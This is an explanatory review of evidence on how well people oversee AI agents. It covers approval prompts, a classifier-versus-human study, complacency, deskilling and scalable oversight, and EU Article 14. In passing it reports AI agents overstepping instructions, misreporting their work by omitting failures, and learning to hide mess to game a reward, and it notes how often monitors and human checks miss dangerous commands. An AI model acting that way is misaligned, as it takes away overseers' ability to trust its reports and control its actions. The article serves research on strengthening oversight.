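Before Anthropic made auto mode the default in Claude Code, it compared the mode's classifier with human reviewers. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a test environment rather than on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour mattered. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so approving it did no harm.

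The testers refused the dangerous command in 143 of 1,053 cases, or 13.6 per cent. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 per cent. Anthropic also reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that testers approved, while testers refused 6 that the classifier allowed. The other figures follow by subtraction:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
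| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Requiring approval from both the classifier and a human reviewer would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6 per cent. That is 0.6 percentage points more than the classifier achieved alone.

If testers and the classifier had made unrelated mistakes, testers would have refused about 16 of the 116 commands the classifier allowed. They refused only 6, so the commands that got past the classifier were probably harder for people to recognise as dangerous too. In practice, a reviewer who sees only what a good classifier lets through might do even worse, because dangerous commands would be rarer still.

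The low detection rate fits the prevalence effect, but the study didn't test whether rarity caused it, since no group saw dangerous commands more often. Some testers may not have understood the command. The researchers could have checked this by asking another group to judge the same commands with nothing else to do, much as Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh did in their flight simulator. Anthropic doesn't report such a group, so we can't tell how many of the 910 approvals came from inattention and how many from not understanding the command.

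Other testers may have understood the command and decided that it could do no damage in a test environment. This would be normal. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 82 per cent of the 107 practitioners who answered questions about permissions were more willing to grant permission in a controlled or isolated environment.

The testers also had nothing of their own to lose. Developers might read more closely when a mistake could destroy their work, but higher stakes don't seem to guarantee this. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. For six of the seven kinds of action in the survey, the 65 who worked on safety-critical systems reported approving actions without close review more often than the others did.

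Anthropic had a commercial interest in the result, because it was justifying a change to its product. It had also built the classifier, so the comparison favoured the classifier if the study's commands resembled those it was designed to block. Anthropic reports that in an earlier test on 52 real cases in which Claude had overstepped its instructions, the classifier missed 17 per cent. In some of those cases an employee had refused the action, so people who know their own systems do catch some dangers. Anthropic called auto mode "arguably a regression" for anyone who carefully reviews every action.

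Simon Willison, an independent software developer, accepted that constant approvals don't keep people safe. He also pointed out that the classifier had let 11 per cent of the dangerous commands through.

In addition to the experiment, Anthropic studied real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, all from users who had agreed to share data. An AI model graded the harm in each one. Harm counted as serious if it was at least as bad as deleting rows from a live database. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3 per cent of the manually approved sessions and 2.4 per cent of the auto mode sessions.

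This comparison avoids the artificial setting but has other problems. Users chose their own modes, and Anthropic recommends personal review for high-stakes changes to live systems, so the manual sessions may have included more dangerous work. The percentages also depend on what the safety systems flag, so auto mode would look safer than it is if they flagged more of its sessions over trivial matters.

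People did much better in an experiment where unwanted actions were common. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had requested, such as reading bank transactions or posting publicly about a trip. The 34 participants who had to approve every action blocked these seven actions 59.6 per cent of the time.

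Rarity is only one possible reason for the gap between 59.6 and 13.6 per cent. Yan's prompts also described each action in plain language, and the whole task took participants less than two and a half minutes. Some of the unrequested actions were fairly welcome too. Thirty of the 34 let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, but only seven let it post about the trip.

Signal detection theory suggests a way to check whether rarity could account for the gap. Yan's participants refused 5.9 per cent of the actions that the task required, which are the false alarms here. Their sensitivity was therefore

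d′ = z(0.596) − z(0.059) ≈ 1.8.

If Anthropic's testers were equally good at telling dangerous commands from harmless ones but less willing to refuse, a detection rate of 13.6 per cent would correspond to a false-alarm rate of about 0.2 per cent. A much higher false-alarm rate would mean that they were also worse at distinguishing the two. Anthropic hasn't published its testers' false-alarm rate.

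Another of Yan's results is evidence against the idea that people miss problems simply because they are rare. A model approved eight harmless actions for a second group of 44 participants, so seven of their ten prompts concerned unrequested actions. If the prevalence effect applied, this group should have caught more, but it blocked 53.9 per cent, slightly less than the first group. Ten prompts may be too few for people to learn how common the problem is. These participants may also have relied on the model to deal with anything serious.

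People can miss errors even when errors are common. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete six Python programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, visibly failed a set of checks in two, and passed the checks but contained a hidden defect in two. Although the instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functions, participants fixed only 28 of the 71 hidden defects for which the researchers had results.

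Participants were also often confident when they were wrong. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they missed the defect, they rated their confidence in the result at 4 or 5 out of 5. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. The tasks varied in difficulty, with participants fixing 8 per cent of the defects in one and 75 per cent in another. This detection rate isn't directly comparable with the one for dangerous commands, because a dangerous command is visible on the screen, while a defect may take several minutes of testing to find.

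### Detection falls with exposure

In Anthropic's experiment, testers refused about 17 per cent of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's performance stayed the same throughout.

The fall in detection is large in relative terms, but it explains few of the misses. Testers missed about 83 per cent of the dangerous commands even before they had seen many prompts.

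A lack of understanding can't easily explain the decline, because a command doesn't become harder to understand after 50 prompts. But each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late figures come from different people. Anthropic doesn't report whether it randomized the command's position. If it didn't, the testers who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who approved everything quickly from the start.

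The missing false-alarm rate also makes it impossible to tell whether approval fatigue made testers worse at recognising danger or only less willing to refuse.

The experiment also can't separate tiredness from learning, and nobody appears to have tested whether a break helps.

Dissanayake and colleagues found the opposite trend. Participants fixed 10 of 36 hidden defects (27.8 per cent) in the first round of three tasks and 18 of 35 (51.4 per cent) in the second. Between rounds they saw how their first three solutions had performed, so they learned about any defects they had missed. The improvement agrees with the older finding that feedback limits the decline in vigilance. It doesn't prove that feedback was the cause, because every participant received feedback and also had more practice by the second round.

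Evidence for longer periods comes only from people's own accounts. Salerno and colleagues surveyed practitioners, 33.6 per cent of whom said they had become less careful about permission requests over time. About 48 per cent said they read requests carefully, 34 per cent skimmed them and 21 per cent approved them by default. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something", which they said defeated the purpose of working faster.

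Such answers probably overstate how careful people are. They also can't show how many dangerous requests people approved, since a developer who skims requests to run tests may still carefully check a request to delete a database. About 77 per cent of the practitioners said they took more care over requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges.

### People check reliable machines less

According to Anthropic, Claude Code users approve 97 per cent of permission prompts. In an earlier article, the company put the rate at 93 per cent. Neither rate shows how carefully users read the prompts, since most of the requests are probably harmless.

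Users reject 39 per cent of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval. Anthropic concludes that they examine plans more closely than individual actions. This is plausible, since a plan explains in ordinary language what the agent intends to do, and approving a poor one may waste an hour of work. But plans are probably also wrong more often than commands, so users would reject more of them even if they read both with equal care. A plan can be too complicated or leave something out, while a command to run the tests gives users little to object to.

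Many Claude Code users avoid permission prompts. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks bypassed. About 62 per cent of users have at some point either bypassed the checks or told it to stop asking about a type of shell command.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used data from Claude Code to study how oversight changes with experience. New users let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, and experienced users did so in more than 40 per cent. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users.

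Anthropic sees this as a change of strategy. New users approve each action in advance, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. This would make experienced users more like the supervisors Sheridan described. It also counts against the idea that people simply stop paying attention to an agent once they trust it.

The rise in interruptions has a less flattering explanation too. A user who receives prompts can stop the agent by refusing one, but a user without prompts can only interrupt. Suppose a new user's turn includes two prompts and the user refuses 3 per cent of prompts. The chance of at least one refusal is

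1 − 0.97² ≈ 6 per cent,

on top of the 5 per cent chance of an interruption. If refusals don't count as interruptions, new users may correct the agent at least as often as experienced ones.

Experienced users may also give the agent harder tasks, which offer more reasons to interrupt. And an interruption doesn't necessarily prevent harm. When Wu and colleagues asked developers why they intervened, 65 per cent said the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction, and 34 per cent mentioned a risky or destructive command. Supervisors can notice when an agent misunderstands its task but miss dangerous actions it takes while doing the task they asked for.

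Wu and colleagues' survey found little sign that developers who give agents more autonomy compensate by checking them more closely. These developers generally approved more actions without close review, and they were no more likely to use other safeguards. Overall, 64 per cent of developers often approved at least one kind of action without close review. The figure was 61 per cent among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code and 67 per cent among the rest, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

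Developers who knew about the risks weren't more careful either. Of the developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70 per cent often approved some kind of action without close review, compared with 43 per cent of those who hadn't. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users probably hear about more problems and approve more requests.

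The survey has the usual weaknesses of self-reports. Wu and colleagues also discarded 380 of 583 submissions, including suspected bots, duplicates and surveys completed too quickly, so the remaining sample may not represent developers in general.

Complacency research also predicts that people check more after a machine visibly fails. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects when the previous task had contained a visible failure. When a correctly completed task came in between, they fixed only 1 of 11. A single success seems to have undone the effect of the failure.

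But the second figure comes from only six people. Across all tasks, participants fixed about 39 per cent of hidden defects before seeing a visible failure in that round and 40 per cent afterwards. The researchers examined the timing after finding no overall difference, which makes the striking contrast more likely to be a fluke.

Less checking may also be reasonable. Anthropic reports that average interventions per Claude Code session among its staff fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on the staff's hardest tasks doubled. An agent that makes fewer mistakes needs fewer corrections, so the fall alone doesn't prove that staff became complacent.

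### Skills fade

Bainbridge expected operators to lose the skills they would need when automation failed. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, extend this to AI agents and argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". In their view, people who delegate their work lose the judgement and knowledge they need to check it, and approval fatigue reduces their attention. The argument is plausible, but much of its evidence comes from other uses of AI, such as writing essays and asking chatbots questions. To test it directly, researchers would have to measure how well the same people supervise agents before and after months of use.

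The closest long-term evidence comes from medicine. During a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. An AI system can mark possible growths on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that began using such a system in late 2021. The centres then used it on some days and not on others.

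The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before AI was introduced and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of 795 examinations before and 22.4 per cent of 648 examinations after, a fall of 6 percentage points, or about a fifth. The average number of advanced adenomas, which are more dangerous, did not change.

The study compared two periods and did not randomly assign doctors to use AI. Patients in the second period were slightly younger and included more men. The decline remained after adjusting for age and sex, but other differences between the periods could have contributed. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), advised against concluding that AI alone caused the decline. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and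 clinical reasoning, found no other study with direct evidence of lost clinical skill.

If AI did cause the decline, the doctors may have got used to looking for the system's marks and searched less carefully on days without them. A few months seems too short for them to have forgotten how to find adenomas, since they had been practising for almost 28 years on average. Searching less carefully would be closer to complacency than to the loss of skill that Bainbridge had in mind, and it might disappear once the doctors stopped using AI.

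A Norwegian trial supports this possibility. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they used AI, while they used it and after it was removed. The table gives the share of examinations in which they found at least one polyp of 5 mm or larger.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
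|---|---|---|---|
| 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the less experienced doctors while they were using it. Neither group did significantly better or worse after it was gone than before.

The two studies don't necessarily conflict. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. The Norwegian trial also ignored polyps smaller than 5 mm, so it would have missed a decline that affected only those. A modest loss of skill would also fit both results. The odds ratio compares the odds of finding a growth after AI with the odds before it, and a value below 1 means a decline. Its 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 0.53 to 0.89 in Poland and from 0.76 to 1.12 for the experienced Norwegian doctors, so a value of about 0.8 lies within both.

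People who learn a job with AI face a different risk, because they may never acquire the skill. Salerno and colleagues cite Balepur and colleagues, who found that students with coding agents did better on their initial tasks but understood the code less well. The finding doesn't show how well the students would later supervise an agent, or whether they would catch up with practice.

Programming skill seems to help people oversee a coding agent. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, beginners fixed 17 per cent of the hidden defects, intermediate programmers 39 per cent and advanced programmers 57 per cent. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. The experiment had only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, and participants rated their own skill, so the percentages are uncertain. If the pattern holds, experience with agents won't replace programming skill.

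### The predictions and the evidence

"Supported" in this table means the evidence from people overseeing AI agrees with the prediction, even if it doesn't establish the cause. The evidence on fading skills comes from doctors who used AI as an aid.

| Prediction | Verdict | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| People miss many rare dangers | Supported | Testers approved 910 of 1,053 dangerous commands |
| They miss a larger share when dangers are rarer | Mixed | People caught more in a study where unwanted actions were common, but removing harmless prompts didn't help |
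| Detection falls during a session | Mixed | It fell from about 17 to 5 per cent among testers, but rose among programmers who received feedback |
| A break restores detection | Untested | No study compared reviewers with and without a break |
| People check individual actions less as they get used to an agent | Supported | Experienced users approve automatically in twice as many sessions, and a third of practitioners say they have become less careful |
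| People check more after a visible failure | Mixed | They found more defects in the next task, but not overall |
| People miss more when they have other work | Untested | The testers were coding, but no group only reviewed prompts |
| A "safe" label makes people approve things they would otherwise refuse | Untested | Programmers accepted faulty code that had passed checks, but nobody reviewed the same code without them |
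| Frequent false warnings make people dismiss real ones | Untested | No study varied the share of false warnings |
| Skills fade when people rely on AI | Mixed | Polish doctors found fewer adenomas without AI; Norwegian doctors showed no significant change |
| People struggle to take over after an agent has worked alone | Untested | No study timed developers as they took over unfinished work |
| Users misjudge which permissions are in force | Untested | No study compared users' beliefs with their settings |

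## What changes when the machine is more capable than its supervisor?

Most of the predictions in that table come from studies of aircraft, plants and laboratory gauges. Supervisors in those studies usually had training, watched a process with known limits, could read instruments that worked independently of the controller, and could recognise a failure when they looked at it. People who oversee AI agents often lack some or all of these advantages, although they have others, such as the ability to undo much of an agent's work.

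### The supervisor and the task

Nuclear operators need a licence, and Sheridan and Hennessy considered experienced participants essential even for research on supervisory control. But anyone can start an AI agent. As Mitchell and colleagues point out, that person also has to oversee it, judging whether each step is safe while pursuing their own goal. This makes oversight harder, though carmakers had already handed supervision to drivers with no special training.

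Training also helps supervisors of AI less than it helps power station operators. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, point out that licensed operators learn about machines whose principles engineers understand well, which isn't true of AI models. They propose oral examinations for people who use AI to build AI, but these would not require anyone to explain the root causes of a model's behaviour, because the industry doesn't know enough to do so.

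People who use AI agents have one advantage over plant operators because they chose the goal themselves and can often tell when the agent has misunderstood it.

A chemical plant has a fixed set of valves, temperatures and pressures, and a display can show the permitted range for each. Unforeseen faults still occur, but engineers know most of the plant's behaviour in advance. Mitchell and colleagues argue that nobody can list all of an AI agent's possible actions and failures, because developers build agents to work out for themselves how to do new tasks.

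Harm can also build up from actions that each look harmless. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that handles dozens of a research leader's emails an hour, drafting replies and declining minor requests. Suppose it politely declines nearly every request from students. Each refusal seems sensible, and the leader may notice the pattern only when students stop writing. Having the leader approve every email would prevent this, but it would also remove most of the benefit of using the agent.

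Open-ended tasks therefore make oversight harder, but software lets a developer restore some limits. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), a research agenda, suggested letting a learning machine act freely wherever people could recover from even its worst action. For example, it could try out maneuvers with a small helicopter high above the ground, where someone would have time to rescue the aircraft. Similarly, a developer can let a coding agent act freely inside a sandbox, an environment where its actions can't affect anything outside. Version control, which stores earlier versions of every file, also lets the developer reverse the agent's changes, an option that reactor operators don't have.

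*Regulating AI Agents* (2026) warns that off switches and rollbacks may not work when an agent acts in unfamiliar situations or does something irreversible. For example, a rollback can't unsend an email.

### Where the supervisor's information comes from

A pressure gauge can keep working when the controller fails. Bainbridge thought it sensible to wire the main displays directly to the plant and use computer-generated displays only for detail. But the instruments and the controller were never completely separate. On Air France 447, the same blocked probes deprived both the autopilot and the pilots of reliable airspeed readings.

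Users often learn what an agent did from a summary the agent wrote. Agents sometimes misreport their work, for instance by leaving out a failure. According to *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026), a person in the loop who receives the wrong evidence provides no meaningful control, so oversight needs an independent basis for judgement.

A user who relies on the agent's summary is worse off than a plant operator with a gauge, but software can supply better instruments than most plants have. Version control shows which lines changed, whatever the summary contains. The program that carries out the agent's tool calls can keep its own log, and the user can run separate tests. The main obstacle is the time it takes to read the results.

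Users can also ask an agent why it did something, which isn't possible with a valve. Baum and colleagues caution that this works less well than asking an employee. A manager can correct a misunderstanding in conversation, but an agent may give a good answer without acting differently afterwards. Answers help most when they lead to something the user can check, so "Which test covers refunds?" is a better question than "Is the code correct?"

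### Errors that look like good work

The double jumps in Mackworth's clock test were easy to see for anyone paying attention, but an agent's mistake may look like good work until a specialist examines it or the consequences appear months later. When the delay is long, supervisors also don't get the feedback that would teach them what to look for.

One of the programs in the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues had to add up a member's charges, and the agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the example supplied with the task would not expose this. A test with a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero. The researchers traced how far participants got in each of the 71 tasks with a hidden defect:

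| Step | Tasks that reached it |
|---|---|
| Did some checking beyond the compulsory test | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed two more defects in other ways. The biggest drop is from tasks where participants checked something to tasks where they checked the right kind of thing. In 23 tasks, they did only generic checks, such as asking the agent to review its own code.

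Let a be the probability that a supervisor examines the work carefully, and k the probability that a careful examination reveals the error. The chance of catching the error is then

q = a × k.

The classic experiments on vigilance and complacency mostly kept k close to 1 and measured changes in a. In the flight simulator experiment, for example, people who had only the gauges to watch caught nearly every failure. Breaks and fewer prompts may raise a, but if k is 0.4, even perfect attention (a = 1) catches only 40 per cent of errors. The older evidence still predicts lapses of attention when AI does the work, but it is much less useful for working out how to raise k.

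### Scalable oversight

Researchers in AI alignment, who try to make AI systems do what people intend, use the term scalable oversight for supervising systems whose work people can't readily judge. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* introduced the term to describe a problem in training. Suppose a robot is being trained to clean an office. The best measure of its work is how satisfied the user would be after inspecting the room for hours, but nobody has time to do that for every training example. Developers have to use signals that are quicker to check, such as whether any dirt is visible, so the robot may learn to hide the mess under the rug.

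In 2016, then, the shortage was mainly of time. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), Jan Leike and colleagues wanted to extend training to work too complex for people to evaluate directly. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) defined the problem as supervising systems that may be better than people at most of the skills a task needs. Some researchers at Google DeepMind now call this "amplified oversight", because "scalable" can also mean checking many outputs.

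Most of the proposed methods use AI to help the supervisor. Suppose a coding agent has rewritten the online shop's tax calculation for twenty countries, and the developer knows little about tax. In one method, AI critiques, a second model looks for flaws in the code. A critique might be that the code charges the full rate on children's clothes in a country that exempts them. The developer then only has to confirm that one point.

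In 2018, Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed debate, a method in which two models argue for opposite answers and the developer decides between them. The method depends on a lie being easier to refute than to defend.

The third method breaks the task into parts that a person can check. The developer might compare each country's rates with an official table, then check how the code rounds amounts and handles refunds. Checking the parts separately can miss an error in how they fit together.

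### Does AI help people judge better?

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) asked people recruited online to judge the accuracy of 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models. An AI fact-checker with a search engine judged the same sentences and gave a confidence score for each verdict. For the 280 sentences with the lowest scores, the researchers replaced the AI's verdict with the majority vote of several people.

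| Who judged the sentences | Correct |
|---|---|
| One person without help | 75.1% |
| Majority vote of people without help | 80.6% |
| AI alone | 87.7% |
| AI, with people judging the 280 doubtful sentences | 89.3% |
| The same, with people seeing the evidence the AI had found | 91.3% |

The AI was better overall, but on the 280 doubtful sentences it scored 60.5 per cent and the unaided majority 71.3 per cent. Handing these sentences to people therefore added

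(280 ÷ 1,918) × (71.3 − 60.5) ≈ 1.6 percentage points.

Jain and colleagues also compared nine forms of AI help on the doubtful sentences. People did better than an unaided group only when they saw search results and quotations without the AI's reasoning or verdict. Individual accuracy was 73.3 per cent with this form of help and 69.3 per cent with none. Adding the reasoning and verdict helped when the AI was right but hurt when it was wrong, which is typical of automation bias.

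The increase from 89.3 to 91.3 per cent may partly reflect practice, because the people who saw the evidence took part later and some had done the task before. In a round after that, the AI combined with unaided people reached 90.3 per cent, and showing people the evidence no longer made a significant difference. People who saw the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence did worse than those with no help.

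*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested debate in five experiments with 507 people in total. Participants chose between two statements about an unfamiliar scientific or technical development. Some then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and chose again, and their accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent. Others questioned a single AI adviser that argued for an assigned answer, right or wrong. Their accuracy went from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent, a change that chance could easily explain.

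The improvement after debate was statistically significant, but 57.6 per cent is not far above chance. The percentages imply that about 90 people read these debates, which gives a margin of error of roughly 10 points. These readers also started lower than the people with a single adviser, so they had more room to improve. Combining several people's votes, weighted by confidence, gave 65.3 per cent, while group discussion of the debate added nothing. Replacing the human judges with weaker AI models gave inconsistent results. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8 to 90.4 per cent but cut that of a small open model, Gemma-3-4B, from 72.3 to 47.5 per cent.

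An earlier experiment shows that AI help can make people more accurate but still leave them less accurate than the AI. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, gave 192 people difficult questions about law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Participants, who knew that their chatbot was usually right, scored 55 per cent before consulting it and 71 per cent afterwards. The chatbot alone scored 75 per cent, so they would have done better to accept all its answers. Reading arguments for both sides made people more accurate when the chatbot was wrong, but did not clearly improve their accuracy overall.

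Bowman and colleagues found that people with a chatbot beat both the chatbot and unaided people. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and concluded that participants probably succeeded partly by answering what they already knew and deferring to the model on the rest. That advantage over the chatbot alone shrinks as models learn more. Consistent with this, Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues' review of 106 experiments found that people and AI together did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone, but tended to beat both when the people were better than the AI. Jain and colleagues' method works because it finds the cases where people are still better, and a stronger model may leave fewer of them.

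### What decision aids left unsolved

Engineers have built decision aids for supervisors for decades. *Decision Support in Supervisory Control of High-risk Industrial Systems* (Rasmussen and Goodstein, 1987) considers how to divide decisions among a dangerous plant's designers, operators and automation. Bainbridge cites a study in which a computer aid made performance worse, because operators still made the decisions themselves and also had to check the computer.

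Jain and colleagues' first results also fit the advice that came with the four-stage model, because the most useful aid automated information gathering and left the verdict to people.

Classic supervisory control theory had no method for a supervisor who can't tell a good result from a bad one. Sheridan's formula for how often to look at a machine assumes that v, the value of a control setting in a given state, is known. In scalable oversight, the supervisor has trouble estimating v. Sheridan and Hennessy came close to identifying this problem in 1984, when they listed high-level cognitive interaction between supervisor and computer among the unsolved problems. Critiques and debates are meant to help by adding another machine's judgement, which may also need checking.

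### An old problem or a new one?

The operators Bainbridge described also had to check a computer that made better decisions than they did, which she called "an impossible task". On this view, AI has made an old problem much larger. If someone had to follow the computer's decisions in detail, she wanted it to use methods and a pace that the person could follow, even if that made it somewhat less efficient.

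*Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem* makes the related argument that the difficulty of oversight depends on how much effort people can spend judging each action. Bodkin and colleagues expect AI to produce more work than people can review long before it produces work that experts can't understand. They report that AI already writes at least three-quarters of the new code at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and quote an OpenAI researcher who barely looks at raw code any more.

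In the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike gives a reason to expect that supervising a more capable machine will be different in kind. He argues that AI progress lets machines do harder tasks but doesn't improve people's ability to judge them reliably, so beyond some point human feedback alone will start to fail.

Plant controllers and AI agents also differ in how they are made. A plant's controller was faster than its operator and could take more factors into account, but engineers had written its rules and could take their time checking them. Nobody wrote the rules by which an AI agent chooses its next step, so there may be no specification to check its decisions against.

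The older view fits errors like the ignored refund better, because a specialist with enough time would find them. The supervisor lacks time or skill. The newer view applies when even the best specialists can't judge the work, however long they take. Experiments on scalable oversight can hardly test that case, because researchers need to know the right answer to score the participants. Bowman and colleagues proposed using tasks that specialists can do but that unaided non-specialists and current AI systems can't. Such experiments can show whether AI helps an ordinary person judge more like a specialist, but using the same methods on work that no specialist can judge requires extrapolation.

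## Which forms of human oversight does the evidence support?

Lawmakers have required human oversight of some AI systems before researchers have established how well people can provide it. The best-known rule, Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, lets companies choose among methods that differ greatly in how much they depend on someone paying attention.

### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 covers "high-risk" AI systems, which the law's annexes define mostly by their use. An agent that screens job applicants would normally qualify, while one that fixes an online shop's tax bug would not. According to the official text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the company that provides such a system must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The design has to enable overseers to do five things:

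| What overseers must be able to do | With an agent that screens job applicants |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies | Notice that it has begun to reject nearly everyone with a career break |
| Remain aware of automation bias | Remember that a confident recommendation may be wrong |
| Interpret its output correctly | Know that a score of 80 doesn't mean an 80 per cent chance of doing the job well |
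| Disregard, override or reverse its output, or not use it at all | Interview someone whom the agent rejected |
| Intervene, or stop it safely | Halt it before it sends the rejection emails |

An extra rule applies to systems that identify people at a distance, for instance by matching faces in a crowd against a database. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although EU or national law can waive this for policing, migration, border control and asylum. If each checker wrongly confirmed 30 per cent of false matches and their mistakes were unrelated, both would confirm 9 per cent. But two people looking at the same convincing false match may well make the same mistake, so the real benefit is probably smaller.

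Article 14 does not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as toys and medical devices. The regulation's preamble gives late technical standards as one reason. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change.

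### Green's objection

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) surveyed 41 policies from around the world. Twenty restricted decisions made "solely" by a machine, fourteen emphasised human discretion, and seven called for "meaningful" human involvement. Green argues that all of them assume people can oversee algorithms in ways that most of the evidence suggests they can't.

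An agency can get around a ban on solely automated decisions by adding an employee who approves everything. Discretion lets people correct a machine, but they often use it badly. Judges in several parts of the United States frequently overrode an algorithm's advice to release defendants before trial, and often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. Police in London judged a facial recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they were. Several policies rely on explanations to make human involvement meaningful, but in some experiments explanations increased people's trust in wrong recommendations. Automation bias persists even after people are trained and explicitly told to check the machine, so a law that asks overseers to "remain aware" of the bias may do little to prevent it.

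Green also objects to how blame is assigned when a system fails. In Detroit, police arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match, and both the police chief and the companies behind the system blamed the investigators. The chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time. In Green's view, the people who chose to use the system were more responsible than the people who operated it.

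Green proposes "institutional oversight" instead. Before using an algorithm, a government agency would have to explain in writing why the algorithm suits the decision and give evidence that any planned human oversight works. The agency could go ahead only after public review and approval.

People do sometimes catch a machine's errors. Child welfare workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of the mistakes made by an algorithm that scored reports of neglect. Green's claim that judging a prediction is harder than making one is plausible when the question is whether a defendant will commit another crime, but much less so when it is whether a command would delete a live database. Green also uses "human oversight" to mean a person's judgement when an algorithm produces a decision, so the argument against it doesn't apply to limits that people set beforehand.

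The objection is most useful as a reason to demand evidence. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires "effective" oversight and lists what overseers must be enabled to do, but it sets no minimum for how often they succeed. A hiring agent could arguably satisfy every item on the list while its overseers missed most of its mistakes.

### Four conditions for an effective overseer

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, try to define what "effective" means. They take the purpose of oversight to be reducing risk, and argue that a person is effective if and only if they meet four conditions. The agent that deletes old log files shows how a user could fail each one:

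| Condition | Meaning | How the user could fail it |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | The person can change what happens | The agent deletes the files before the user can answer |
| Epistemic access | The person knows enough about the situation and the options | Nothing shows that the lawyers need the log from March |
| Self-control | The person can choose an action and carry it out, which includes staying attentive | After 200 prompts, the user can no longer concentrate |
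| Fitting intentions | The person wants to reduce the risk | The user mainly wants to clear the disk before lunch |

In this account, someone who meets all of the first three conditions is morally responsible. An overseer who lacks one of them can't prevent the harm and doesn't deserve blame for it, which fits Green's complaint about scapegoats. *Don't blame me* (2026) reports a drone experiment in which overseers without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker link between their actions and a crash. This finding is about how responsible people felt, which may differ from how well they could have prevented the crash.

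Article 14 covers the first three conditions fairly well but barely touches on intentions. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a manager who must both protect applicants from unfair treatment and invite only the best candidates. People who use AI agents have a similar conflict, because each agent action they refuse delays their own work. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) recommends making the overseer's job motivating and satisfying. This may improve intentions, but it can't stop an overseer who means harm.

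The conditions help explain why oversight failed, but they don't predict whether it will succeed. Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave open how much knowledge or self-control is enough, since this depends on the setting. A willing and well-informed reviewer may still miss a rare danger, and only a test can show how often this happens.

### Approving actions or plans

A user who must approve every action an agent takes can in principle stop any harmful one, but the testers in Anthropic's study refused fewer than one dangerous command in seven. The main objection is that nearly all approval requests are for harmless actions, and reviewing them uses up the attention that the dangerous ones need. Requiring approval for every action still makes sense for a short task with a few consequential steps, if the user understands each of them.

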